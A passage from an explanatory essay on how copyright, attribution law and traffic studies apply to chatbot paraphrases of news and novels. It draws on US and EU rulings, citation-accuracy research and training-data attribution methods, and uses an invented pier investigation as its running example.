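That doesn't explain why McMahon and Stein reached different results on news. The most likely explanation is that the examples were different. Here are three versions of the three-sentence pier passage, which began with divers finding rot and ended with the insurer's threat.

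| Version | Wording | Longest run shared with the source | Closest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Pier supports rotten. Findings shelved, public reassured. Insurer forced repairs. | 1 | *New York Times v. Microsoft*: claim dismissed |
| Copying mixed with close paraphrase | After a storm one winter, divers found rot in the east pier's pilings. The board shelved what they wrote and told passengers that the landing was safe, and it paid for repairs only when its insurer threatened to cancel the policy. | 10 | *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*: claim continues |
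| Close paraphrase alone | From divers who went down after a storm one winter, the port authority learned that the pier's supports were rotting. It shelved their findings and assured the public there was no danger, until the prospect of losing its insurance made it pay for the work. | 2 | None of the three; the Comline ruling of 1999 is closest |

The passage is so short that none of these versions is likely to infringe by itself, but the same differences could occur across a whole article. The notes are much shorter than the source and don't reuse its sentences. The mixed version keeps the source's order and much of its phrasing, so a judge could conclude that it copied more than facts.

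Close paraphrases are the hardest outputs to judge, and the ones that methods against verbatim copying are most likely to leave. None of the three rulings addresses close paraphrase alone in a news case. The publishers in *Cohere* relied on examples that combined it with copied phrases, so it's hard to know whether the paraphrase alone would have been enough. The Comline ruling suggests it sometimes could be, since the English abstracts in that case shared almost no words with the Japanese articles.

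A developer who removed all the copied phrases would therefore make a claim like the one in *Cohere* harder to bring, but not necessarily impossible. Removing them would do little against a claim over the summary of *A Game of Thrones*, because Stein didn't judge that summary by its longest run of matching words.

The complaints may also make the chatbots look more different than they are. Publishers choose which examples to include, and a claim with better examples may survive dismissal where another fails. A dismissal based on a few summaries doesn't establish that a chatbot never writes summaries closer to the original. The 75 examples in *Cohere* also don't show how often the model wrote such answers, because the publishers didn't pick them at random.

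### Plot summaries and Wikipedia

In *Copyright Winter Is Coming (to Wikipedia?)* (2025), Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, criticized the *Game of Thrones* ruling. He argues that if a short account of a novel's plot, characters and themes is substantially similar to the novel, then thousands of Wikipedia articles are too, and only fair use protects them. He thinks the ruling undermines the distinction between ideas and expression in fiction.

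The summary's brevity is a good reason to take this seriously. It summarized a book of roughly 300,000 words in a few hundred. The unlawful *Twin Peaks* guide had almost six pages on each episode, while the opera summaries that a court allowed in 1911 were very short. Stein's ruling could make infringement depend on whether a summary mentions the book's main inventions, and it is hard to summarize a novel usefully without mentioning them.

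In Stein's defense, the names and events in the summary are more specific than the theme of a noble family struggling for power. He also decided only that a jury could find infringement, so a jury might still decide the summary was too general to infringe, or a court might hold that it was fair use.

But leaving the problem to fair use puts the burden of proof on the defendant because, as Bibas explains in the Ross case, fair use is a defense. Wikipedia would have a strong argument, since it is free, serves reference and education, and is a poor substitute for reading a novel, but a small website with the same argument may not be able to afford to make it in court.

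The rulings also show that the strength of a copyright claim is a poor guide to how many readers a summary takes away. Few people would read a few hundred words about *A Game of Thrones* instead of the novel, but many might read a summary of a news story instead of the article. Yet Stein let the claim about the novel continue and dismissed the one about the news.

### What the pending OpenAI ruling could add

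Stein had not yet decided the summary judgment motions in the OpenAI cases by mid-November 2026. His decision could go further than the 2025 rulings because both sides have since gathered evidence about what the models produced and how OpenAI used the works. He could rule on fair use, which he left open when he let the novelists' claim proceed.

OpenAI argues that paraphrasing an article's facts "would not matter" legally. Stein's two earlier rulings suggest that this argument is more likely to succeed against the newspapers than against the novelists. Even against the newspapers, it would cover only outputs that took only facts. A ruling that training is fair use would not necessarily settle whether a particular answer copied an article's expression.

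### A European test for chatbot answers

Under a 2019 EU law, press publishers can control how services such as search engines use their publications online, a right that American publishers lack. This right is separate from any copyright in the articles, lasts two years, and doesn't cover individual words or very short extracts. Its scope matters for chatbots that retrieve and reword articles, because a publisher can rely on the right without proving that a journalist's expression was original.

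*Like Company v. Google* is the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites, alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini reproduced its articles several times between June 2023 and May 2024 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). One disputed answer summarized an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The Hungarian court hearing the case asked the Court of Justice how EU law applies.

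On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the court his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*. Such opinions advise the judges before they decide a case but aren't binding. Szpunar (2026) notes that publishers complain that chatbots take articles from their websites without permission or payment, and that the resulting summaries may replace the articles.

He didn't propose a ban on summaries. Закон і Бізнес's *Чатботи зі штучним інтелектом можуть порушувати права видавців преси* (2026), a Ukrainian legal newspaper's report, explains the test he proposed for when using an article to answer a question counts as reproducing it. It has two parts:

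- **Access.** The use can infringe if the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall or a technical block on automated copying.
- **Expression.** The use can infringe if the answer recognizably reproduces the way the article presents the facts, to the point where the user no longer needs to open the original. An answer that only reports the facts is free.

Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, treats these as separate ways to infringe. If so, a chatbot that got past the newspaper's paywall could infringe even if it gave only the one-sentence summary of the pier story. The same sentence would be lawful if the chatbot had found the facts in a free article.

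Where access is lawful, an answer infringes under Szpunar's test only if it both reproduces the article's expression and costs the newspaper readers. An answer can therefore spare someone a visit to the newspaper without infringing. The rearranged version of the pier passage gives all the main facts in new sentences and a new order, so it probably doesn't reproduce the article's form. The version that mixes copying with close paraphrase would be at much greater risk of infringing.

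The outcome is less clear for a close paraphrase that uses new words but keeps the article's order and detail. A thorough paraphrase would avoid copying the protected form if that form is only the phrasing, but if it includes the reporter's arrangement, it could still be recognizable in a paraphrase that shares no phrases with the article. The test would also be hard to apply, because someone who reads a paraphrase instead of the newspaper may do so for the facts, the presentation or both.

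The proposal has a separate standard for the right to make articles available to the public. According to Закон і Бізнес, a chatbot would generally infringe this right if an article's form were systematically recognizable in its answers to relevant queries. This standard would exclude irrelevant conversations, which made up nearly all of those OpenAI counted.

The chatbot's provider would be liable if reproducing articles this way was part of its business model or if it failed to take adequate steps to prevent it. Developers therefore have a reason to reduce recognizable copying. They could respond by suppressing matching phrases, but it is unclear whether a court would consider that adequate if close paraphrases remained.

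Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) describes the opinion as bad news for Google, which is true of the part about chatbot answers but less true of the rest. Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because training isn't an "online use" of them. He also thought that EU law's exception for text and data mining generally permits training, though he could revise that view in a later case. If the court agreed with him, publishers would have to base their claims more on what chatbots produce.

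A right to object to those answers helps publishers only if they can realistically use it. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about markets in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central one, in his view, is that publishers can bargain, which he says no competition authority has found. A small publisher that depends on Google for visitors might accept poor terms, or none, even if the law allowed it to refuse.

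Like Company might not win under the proposed test either, a possibility Rijo also raises. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes the chatbot's text as "partially identical" to the publisher's page, which could mean anything from a shared headline to most of an article. The Court of Justice will decide what EU law requires, and the Hungarian court will then have to compare the chatbot's answer about the dolphins with the article.

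## Testing for attribution: whether credit survives the rewording

The Hungarian court can compare Gemini's answer with the dolphin article because Like Company knew which article to bring. Someone reading a chatbot's answer usually doesn't know which article it drew on, and if the answer is a close paraphrase, they can't find the source by searching for an exact sentence. Rewording can therefore make the attribution problem worse by removing the easiest way to restore missing credit.

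The reporter behind the pier investigation has the same difficulty. They can search the web for their own sentences and ask for credit where they find them, but they can't search for every possible restatement.

### How paraphrasing tools hid their sources

Scientific journals had this problem before chatbots were common. For *Tortured phrases* (2021), Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov collected phrases from published papers that had replaced the words of standard terms with synonyms. "Artificial intelligence" had become "counterfeit consciousness", and "random forest", a statistical method, had become "arbitrary timberland". They could produce similar phrases by entering the standard terms into Spinbot, a website that swaps words for synonyms.

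In May 2021 they searched a database of academic papers for 30 of these phrases, and the journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most matches. One of its papers, on nursing patients after heart valve replacement, included a reworded description of a water leak detector from an electronics website, without credit. The sentences had changed, but the chip's part number, MAX934, had not. Another paper garbled the abstract of a study of Turkish tweets, yet all five of the study's accuracy figures came through intact. (That paper did list the study among its references.)

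Part numbers and exact figures survive rewording because they have no synonyms, and a suspicious reader can search for them. The pier investigation has fewer such details. Searching for "eleven years" and "paint" might lead to the newspaper, but it would also turn up many other pages.

Cabanac later built the Problematic Paper Screener, which searches about 130 million publications a week for known tortured phrases. By the time of his article *Problematic Paper Screener*, the tool had found nearly 19,000 papers with at least five of these phrases and had contributed to more than 1,000 retractions. According to its public page, IRIT's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector*, it flags a paper for five phrases or for a single obvious one. In June 2026, it had flagged only 3% of the papers containing at least one listed phrase. This strict rule protects authors who innocently wrote something like "enormous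 information", but it probably also misses some disguised copying.

The tool can only catch a phrase after someone has noticed it and added it to the list. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found tortured phrases in two of 101 sampled papers, which is consistent with a rate of 0.2% to 7% across the field.

The larger limitation is that this kind of detection works only on bad paraphrases. In Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer*, Cabanac blames the phrases on simple thesaurus software. He and his colleagues had originally suspected advanced language models, but he says that attempts to reproduce the phrases with language models failed. A chatbot would leave "random forest" alone and reword the sentence around it. The count of 19,000 papers therefore covers only clumsy paraphrases, and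 nobody has a comparable count for fluent ones.

### When the system has fetched the page

A chatbot that looks up an article before answering has the article's address, so it can name the source no matter how much it rewords the text. Researchers can measure whether it does so accurately.

One of the largest tests is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems in 31%, according to DW's summary of the same name. That figure includes missing, misleading and incorrect attributions. A missing attribution deprives the newspaper of credit, while an incorrect one may blame it for something it never reported. Earlier that year, Columbia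 Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and judged all of them bad at citing news.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu and Iqbal, 2026) gives more recent figures for AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear with Google search results. Xu and Iqbal submitted 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. They split the answers into 98,020 claims and checked each against the pages cited for it. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims, most often because of omissions.

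The 11% rate isn't directly comparable to the broadcasters' 31%, because it counts individual claims and the broadcasters graded whole answers. If each answer made ten claims, and each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, about 69% of answers would contain at least one unsupported claim. Real errors probably cluster in the same answers, so the true share would be lower.

Results vary widely for "deep research" tools, which run many searches and write a long report. *DeepTRACE* (2025) measured citation accuracy between 40% and 80%. It also found that systems often list links that nothing in the answer cites, which makes the answer look better checked than it is. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports scores on another benchmark of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The two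 benchmarks use different questions and scoring, so the difference in results doesn't show that citation improved.

Some citations name a source that doesn't exist. Naddaf and Quill, in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, report an analysis by *Nature* suggesting that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 may contain invalid references generated by AI. Cabanac, one of the people credited in such references, received an alert that a dental journal had cited his work. He didn't recognize the reference, whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

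Checking that a cited page exists and supports the claim doesn't establish that the credit went to the original source. Suppose a website rewords the newspaper's pier investigation and a chatbot cites the website. The page exists and supports every claim, so the citation counts as accurate, but the newspaper gets no credit. Xu and Iqbal found that nearly 30% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary search results, so a newspaper that ranks first for its own investigation can't assume that Google's AI Overview will cite it.

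To test whether credit survives rewording, researchers could collect stories that one outlet demonstrably broke and others then rewrote, ask chatbots about them, and count how often the answers name the original outlet.

### When the content comes from training

A chatbot that answers without a search has no URL to cite, and the model's parameters don't record which article changed them. Researchers have developed several ways to reconstruct the connection between an answer and its sources afterward.

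OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI, compares an answer with everything the model trained on. For one of the institute's models, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about four and a half seconds. The search is this fast because the developers sorted the training text in advance, listing every position in it in order of the text that follows, much as a dictionary orders words. To look up a phrase, the program finds where the phrase would belong in the list, and the longest match must be next to that point.

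The program repeats this from each starting point in the answer. It keeps roughly one match for every 20 tokens, favoring long matches with rare words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by the words they share with the whole conversation.

OLMoTrace's speed depends on exact matching. Sorting puts identical phrases next to each other but scatters paraphrases, so "the harbor board knew" and "port officials were aware" would be far apart. If OLMoTrace were run on the close paraphrase of the pier story, it would probably miss the newspaper. It might instead highlight "through the tourist season" and show ten travel pages that have nothing to do with the pier. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer or as citations for it.

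Small changes to copied code can make its source harder to trace. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), researchers renamed identifiers in code, such as variable names, without changing the logic. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower than another method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. It did better only on very short passages, which seldom contained a renamed identifier.

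Searching by meaning would avoid this problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that retrieves the training passages whose internal representations are closest to those of the output. Its developers call this similarity a proxy for influence, not a causal account. A passage can resemble the output without having contributed to it.

Influence functions aim at the causal question of how an output would change if the model had trained without a particular document. Retraining once for every document is impractical, so researchers estimate the effect:

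influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here z is the training document, q is the output, and L is the model's prediction error, or loss. ∇L(z) describes how the error on the document changes as each parameter changes, and ∇L(q) does the same for the output. The score is high if similar changes to the parameters would reduce the error on both texts. H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the finished model, and the formula uses it to correct for parameters that matter more than others. The formula doesn't require the two texts to share words, so it could in principle trace a paraphrase. *DATE-LM* (2025) found that methods of this kind beat ordinary word search once the researchers had broken the overlap in wording between outputs and sources.

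Attribution methods are still unreliable for facts. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models on text that included facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They trained matching models without the sentences that linked the two names in each fact. When only the first model got a fact right, it had presumably learned the fact from the removed sentences, so a good method should rank those sentences highest. At best, 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained both names, and 26% when the training text was Wikipedia. With one method, two thirds of the top sentences contained only one name, such as Paris without France. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors like these could lead to unfair compensation and misplaced blame.

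Their retraining also suggests that many facts have no single source, because a model can learn them in more than one way. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts that its training text supported. After the removal, the new model failed on 261 of them but still knew the other 60%. However, the filter may have missed some sentences, and the models were far smaller than current chatbots.

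Tracing a fact to its source documents is even harder when many documents state it. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts and varied how many differently worded documents stated each one. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but under 10% when it had 50. The share found by another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

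Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the loss. If p is the probability the model gives a token, then

∇L(ordinary) = (1 − p) · ∇L(log-odds)

where the log-odds version measures error by comparing p with 1 − p. A trained model is often most confident about the very token that states the fact. If it gives "eleven" a probability of 0.99, the ordinary loss shrinks that token's signal to a hundredth of its log-odds value, and averaging over the document buries it further. Switching to log-odds and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

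So the estimates may soon be good enough to identify the documents that taught a model a fact, but they still wouldn't settle whom to credit. If the model trained on the pier investigation and forty rewrites of it, a perfect method would return all 41 documents, and some of the rewrites might score higher than the original. To work out who reported the story first, we would also need publication dates and some knowledge of who copied whom.

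### Four questions, in order

A test of attribution therefore has to start with the content, because not everything in an answer needs a source.

1. Is it common knowledge? If so, nobody is owed credit.
2. Is it distinctive to one source? If several people found it independently, a citation helps the reader, but any reliable one will do.
3. Does the answer name that source, as opposed to someone who repeated it?
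4. Does the named source support what the answer says?

| What the answer says | Common knowledge? | Distinctive to one source? | Names that source? | Source supports it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden piers need regular inspection | Yes | | | | No credit needed |
| The east pier closed on Monday, which three reporters saw for themselves | No | No | | | Any reliable source will do |
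| The board twice paid to have the cracks painted over, with a link to the newspaper | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| The same, with a link to a website that reworded the newspaper | No | Yes | No | | Fails, though the link supports the claim |
| The same, with no source | No | Yes | No | | Fails |
| The board paid for the paint three times, with a link to the newspaper | No | Yes | Yes | No | Fails: the newspaper gets the blame for an error |

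None of these questions depends on how closely the wording follows the source. The second is the hardest to answer, because forty articles about the paint may all rely on one investigation, in which case the finding is still distinctive to that investigation. The need for credit can also lapse over time. If the scandal became part of local history, a guidebook could mention it without naming the reporter, but a detailed retelling would still need to credit the newspaper.

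### What the law adds

American law protects some credit indirectly. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits intentionally removing or altering copyright management information, which includes a work's title and its author's name (Levi and Broitman, 2024, *Digital Millennium Copyright Act Claims in AI-Training Cases*). It also prohibits distributing copies while knowing that someone removed this information. In both cases, the plaintiff must show that the defendants knew, or had reason to know, that their actions would help or hide copyright infringement.

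Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and Mashable, brought both claims against OpenAI. On December 15, 2025, Stein refused to dismiss either in *Opinion & Order* (2025). Ziff Davis alleged that ChatGPT's output included verbatim copies and close paraphrases. OpenAI objected that the distribution claim required complete copies. Stein replied that Ziff Davis had alleged complete copies, both in ChatGPT's answers and in a sample of training data that OpenAI had published, so he didn't have to decide whether a close paraphrase without the author's name would be enough.

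He also did not decide whether a link counts as copyright information. OpenAI argued that some of the answers did contain this information because they linked to the articles, and the statute's definition does mention links. If courts accept this argument, a chatbot that links to its sources would have a good defense. But these provisions mostly don't cover a paraphrase that takes only facts, because it doesn't infringe copyright and so there is no infringement to conceal.

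Stein's ruling also let Ziff Davis pursue a trademark claim over false credit. Barry Sookman (2025), a lawyer who analyzed the decision, describes the claim as covering output that uses a famous mark but doesn't contain its owner's content. The claim survived only for the Mashable name, because the complaint didn't show that the company's other marks, including CNET, were famous. A local newspaper would have little chance with such a claim.

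Trademark law offers even less to an uncredited author. In *Dastar Corp. v. Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp.* (2003), Fox had let the copyright lapse on a television series about the Second World War. Dastar edited the series and sold it on video as its own product. Fox argued that this misrepresented the videos' origin. The Supreme Court held that "origin" in the trademark statute means the producer of the physical goods, not the author of the ideas or expression in them. Lower courts have generally applied the rule even to works still under copyright. A reporter would therefore probably lose a trademark claim based only on a chatbot's failure to mention their investigation.

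Many countries recognize moral rights, which authors keep even after selling their copyright. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, requires its members to let authors claim authorship of their works. This right never expires in France. United States statutes expressly grant such a right only to creators of certain works of visual art.

Moral rights can cover a paraphrase that reproduces an author's expression, so a French novelist might object to an uncredited retelling that followed the novel closely. They don't require credit for bare facts. British law also excludes works made to report current events from the right to be credited, so the pier reporter couldn't claim that right in Britain even if a website reprinted the article word for word.

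### Whether anyone could credit every influence

In *Dastar*, the Supreme Court worried that requiring sellers to credit everyone behind a work would force them into a "search for the source of the Nile and all its tributaries". A language model has billions of sources. People don't list all their influences either. For example, a columnist who explains why a pier collapsed doesn't credit a chemistry teacher.

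This is a good argument against crediting everything, but under the first two questions, the chemistry teacher already doesn't need to give credit. Neither does a model for most of what it learns, such as grammar, stock plots and facts that many people have reported independently. The rest can be traced to a particular source, and we would normally expect a columnist who took the painted cracks from the newspaper to say so.

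The comparison with people is stronger when the writer has forgotten the source, because readers tend to forgive that. But a chatbot that has just fetched an article still has the source available, so the excuse covers only what it learned in training. Even then, a popular chatbot may leave the same reporter uncredited in thousands of answers, while a columnist's lapse affects only one column.

Requiring the developer to name the training text that influenced the model would be a mistake at present, because only a third of the top-ranked sentences contain the fact, and automatic credit would often go to the wrong people. The chatbot could instead search for a source after drafting its answer. Liu and colleagues mention a similar feature in Google's Gemini, which shows search results that resemble parts of the response.

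Such a search can't establish which sources the model learned from, but it would give readers something to check. The newspaper would get credit if the search found the investigation rather than one of the rewrites. If the search found nothing, the chatbot could say so, which would warn readers not to rely on an accusation against a particular port authority.

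## Testing for market substitution: whether readers still need the source

A link under a chatbot's answer credits the newspaper that the information came from, but the newspaper gains a reader only if someone clicks the link. People who got what they wanted from the answer have little reason to click. Rewording the newspaper's articles protects its readership only if readers come for the wording and not just for the information.

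### Three kinds of loss

American courts consider lost readers mainly when they decide whether copying was fair use. The statute lists four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on "the potential market for or value of the copyrighted work". The Supreme Court has called the fourth the most important. Judges applying it also consider what would happen if everyone copied as the defendant did, so copying that costs the author almost nothing can still count against the defendant.

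Authors and publishers complain of three kinds of loss under this factor. The first is direct substitution, in which the model's output replaces a particular work, as when someone reads a chatbot's version of the pier investigation instead of the newspaper's. The second is market dilution, in which a model helps people produce so many competing works that each author sells less. Thousands of machine-written romance novels could reduce a romance novelist's sales even if none copied a scene from her. The third is the license fee a developer might have paid to train on a work.

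Rewording can prevent only the first of these, and only in part. A novel in entirely new words still competes with other novels, so rewording does not prevent dilution. The license fee is lost when the developer copies the book for training, before the model has written anything.

### Ten thousand readers

Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about the pier investigation (all figures here are invented). Of these people, 6,000 want only the main finding, 3,000 want the whole story but don't care who wrote the sentences, and 600 want the reporter's own writing. The last 400 want something a text answer can't supply, such as the photographs or the scanned inspection reports.

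| What the chatbot provides | Who still visits the newspaper | Visits |
|---|---|---|
| Only a link | Everyone | 10,000 |
| The article verbatim | People who want the photographs and documents | 400 |
| A close paraphrase | Also those who want the reporter's writing | 1,000 |
| A two-sentence summary | Also those who want the whole story | 4,000 |

Replacing the verbatim text with a close paraphrase recovers 600 of the 9,600 lost visits, or about 6%. Cutting the paraphrase down to a summary recovers another 3,000, so for this article the amount of detail in the answer matters five times as much as the wording. Wording would matter much more for a novel. If 9,000 of the 10,000 readers wanted the author's prose, at least 9,000 would still need the book after reading a close paraphrase.

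The table leaves out people who discover the investigation through the chatbot. If the summary also reached 50,000 people who had never heard of the pier, and one in eight of them clicked, the newspaper would gain 6,250 visits, slightly more than it lost.

### Clicks when Google answers first

Google makes a similar argument for its AI Overviews. It says that they help people find useful pages and may increase traffic to publishers. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested this with a randomized experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans, who installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For one group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another group saw Google as usual. (The researchers sent a third group to Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many people dropped out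 that they treat its results as exploratory.)

Overviews appeared, or would have appeared, in about 42% of searches. In those searches, people who saw the overview clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, 38% less than the 0.61 times for people whose extension had removed it. With the overview, 72% of searches led to no such click, compared with 54% without it. The two groups behaved alike in the remaining searches, where the extension had nothing to remove, so the overviews are very probably the cause. Averaged over all searches, clicks fell by roughly 15%.

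People who saw overviews were no more satisfied with their searches, and they didn't run extra searches that might have made up for the lost clicks. In a later article about the study, Agarwal and Sen give a revised figure of 39.8% for the fall in clicks and add that links inside the overviews drew only about 8% of all clicks. Visitors who clicked through didn't stay longer on the sites they reached.

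Agarwal and Sen's result is strong evidence that overviews replace visits, but weak evidence about whether paraphrase does. The extension removed the whole box, which contained an answer and some links and took up a lot of screen space. Overviews reduced clicks only when they were at the top of the page, so some of the loss may have come from pushing the other results down. They also didn't compare overviews that followed a source closely with ones that stated a single fact. Researchers could isolate the effect of paraphrase by keeping the box the same size and randomly varying whether it shows a quotation, a close paraphrase or a short summary.

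Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used observational data covering many more visits. Google made AI overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany or France that year. The researchers compared search traffic to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in German and in French, before and after that May. English traffic fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, a loss they estimate at 100 million visits a month.

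The smaller effect is consistent with the experiment, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole loss occurred there, American traffic fell by about 14%, close to the 15% above. The match is partly luck, since the studies cover different years and websites, and some readers elsewhere saw overviews too. A comparison between languages also can't rule out other events that affected only English readers.

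Wikipedia lets anyone reuse its text with credit and doesn't sell subscriptions or advertising, so it didn't lose sales when it lost these readers. The figure also covers all overviews, not only those that paraphrased Wikipedia.

Other figures are weaker evidence about causes. *Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025) summarizes a Pew Research Center analysis of browsing by 900 American adults, who clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of searches without one. Google may show summaries mainly for easy questions, where people would seldom click on a result anyway. But this probably explains only a little of the gap, because in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people whose overviews had been removed clicked almost as often in searches that would have had one (0.61) as in other searches (0.66).

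Publishers' own figures are harder to interpret. Xu and Iqbal cite a survey of premium publishers in which visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 were down a median of 10% from the year before. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21% of its staff. But overviews can't explain all of that loss, because about two thirds of the period came before they were standard.

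Some evidence suggests that chatbots also bring readers to their sources. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that news publishers lost about 7% of their traffic within six weeks of blocking AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. One possible reason is that chatbots then mentioned the publishers less, so fewer people thought to visit. Publishers chose when to block, so something else may have caused both the decision and the decline. Even if blocking did reduce traffic, a chatbot's paraphrases could still take readers from a newspaper, but fewer than the newspaper would lose by disappearing from the chatbot's answers.

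Older research on news aggregators also found that they helped publishers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite studies in which publishers in Spain lost traffic when Google News became unavailable there. But an aggregator mostly offers headlines and links, like the first row of the table. It leaves readers with a reason to click, which a full answer may not.

### When readers prefer an imitation

Traffic studies can't measure dilution, because a reader who buys a different book doesn't show up as a lost click. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested whether readers would accept AI imitations of literary authors in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked writers from leading American graduate programs to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, and gave the same task to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Then 28 of these writers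 and 516 college-educated general readers chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

When the models had only instructions and sample passages, the trained writers strongly preferred the human work. General readers chose the AI passage for quality in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. After fine-tuning, trained writers had an estimated 58% chance of choosing the AI passage for quality, and general readers had a 70% chance. The paper's odds ratios for these results, 1.87 and 5.42, look larger because they compare the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one.

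The fine-tuned models didn't copy the authors word for word. Their passages scored 0.16 to 0.23 on ROUGE-L against the originals, so a filter for matching words would have found little to block. Generating 100,000 words of raw text this way cost a median of $81 per author, while the trained writers would have charged about $25,000. The raw text would still need a lot of editing.

The low ROUGE-L scores don't rule out close paraphrase, because each writer and model received a detailed description of a real passage by the author and had to write a new passage with the same content. The study can't separate the appeal of the author's style from the appeal of the content, though the human imitators worked from the same descriptions.

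Readers also compared the models' writing with that of human imitators, not with the novelists' own. The results suggest that a machine can imitate a novelist better than a talented graduate student can, but they don't show that the novelist's readers would switch. Someone who wants a favorite author's next book may not accept an imitation, however good, without that author's name on the cover. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only blind preferences, but add that a low price might attract readers who know a machine wrote the book.

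### Two rulings in three days

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in separate cases about a company that had copied books to train its models. They disagreed about whether dilution counts as market harm.

Judge William Alsup ruled first, on June 23, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The authors hadn't alleged that Anthropic's model Claude gave users infringing text, and Anthropic used software to block such text. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, a summary of the ruling, Alsup found that training copies did not displace demand for the authors' books, and he refused to count either lost license fees or "an explosion of competing works". He compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also produces competitors. (He ruled against Anthropic over the pirated books it kept in a permanent library.)

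Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). One person with a model can produce countless books in a tiny fraction of the time it would take a roomful of former schoolchildren. Chhabria considered all three kinds of loss:

- **Direct substitution.** Neither side's expert could get more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book out of Meta's Llama models, so nobody would use Llama to avoid buying one.
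- **License fees.** Chhabria called this argument circular. Anyone who copies without permission deprives the owner of the fee for permission, so if that fee always counted, the fourth factor would favor the owner in every case.
- **Dilution.** He thought this argument could often win. Someone who buys a machine-written romance instead of a human-written one has replaced one with the other, and "indirect substitution is still substitution".

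According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Meta had trained its models to limit how much text they memorized and repeated. This helped Meta defeat the first argument but did not address the third.

Meta won anyway, because the authors had barely mentioned dilution and had no evidence of it. Meta's expert had found no visible effect of Llama 3 on their sales. Chhabria wrote that the authors would have needed to show that Llama can write books that compete with theirs, how many sales those books take, and how much greater the threat is than from a model trained without copyrighted books. The last point may be the hardest to prove. It requires the same kind of comparison that separates copying from coincidence, because the copying didn't cause a flood of romances if a model trained only on old books could have produced it just as well.

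He expected the effect to vary by type of work. Famous novelists would probably keep their readers, but machine-written books might prevent "the next Agatha Christie" from finding an audience. Chakrabarty and colleagues think their results undermine his prediction about well-known authors. Their evidence on this point is weaker than they suggest, because he was describing people who look for a particular author's name, and the readers in their study never saw one.

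Because the authors lost for lack of evidence, Chhabria's account of dilution didn't decide the case, and no other judge has to follow it. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) argues that his account conflicts with *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, in which the Supreme Court limited the fourth factor to market substitution. Chhabria replies that *Campbell* excluded a different kind of harm. A savage review can ruin a book's sales without giving anyone something else to read, whereas a competing novel replaces the book. That is a fair reading of *Campbell*, but it leaves open the harder question of whether a book must resemble the original to count as a substitute.

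### Dilution in the OpenAI cases

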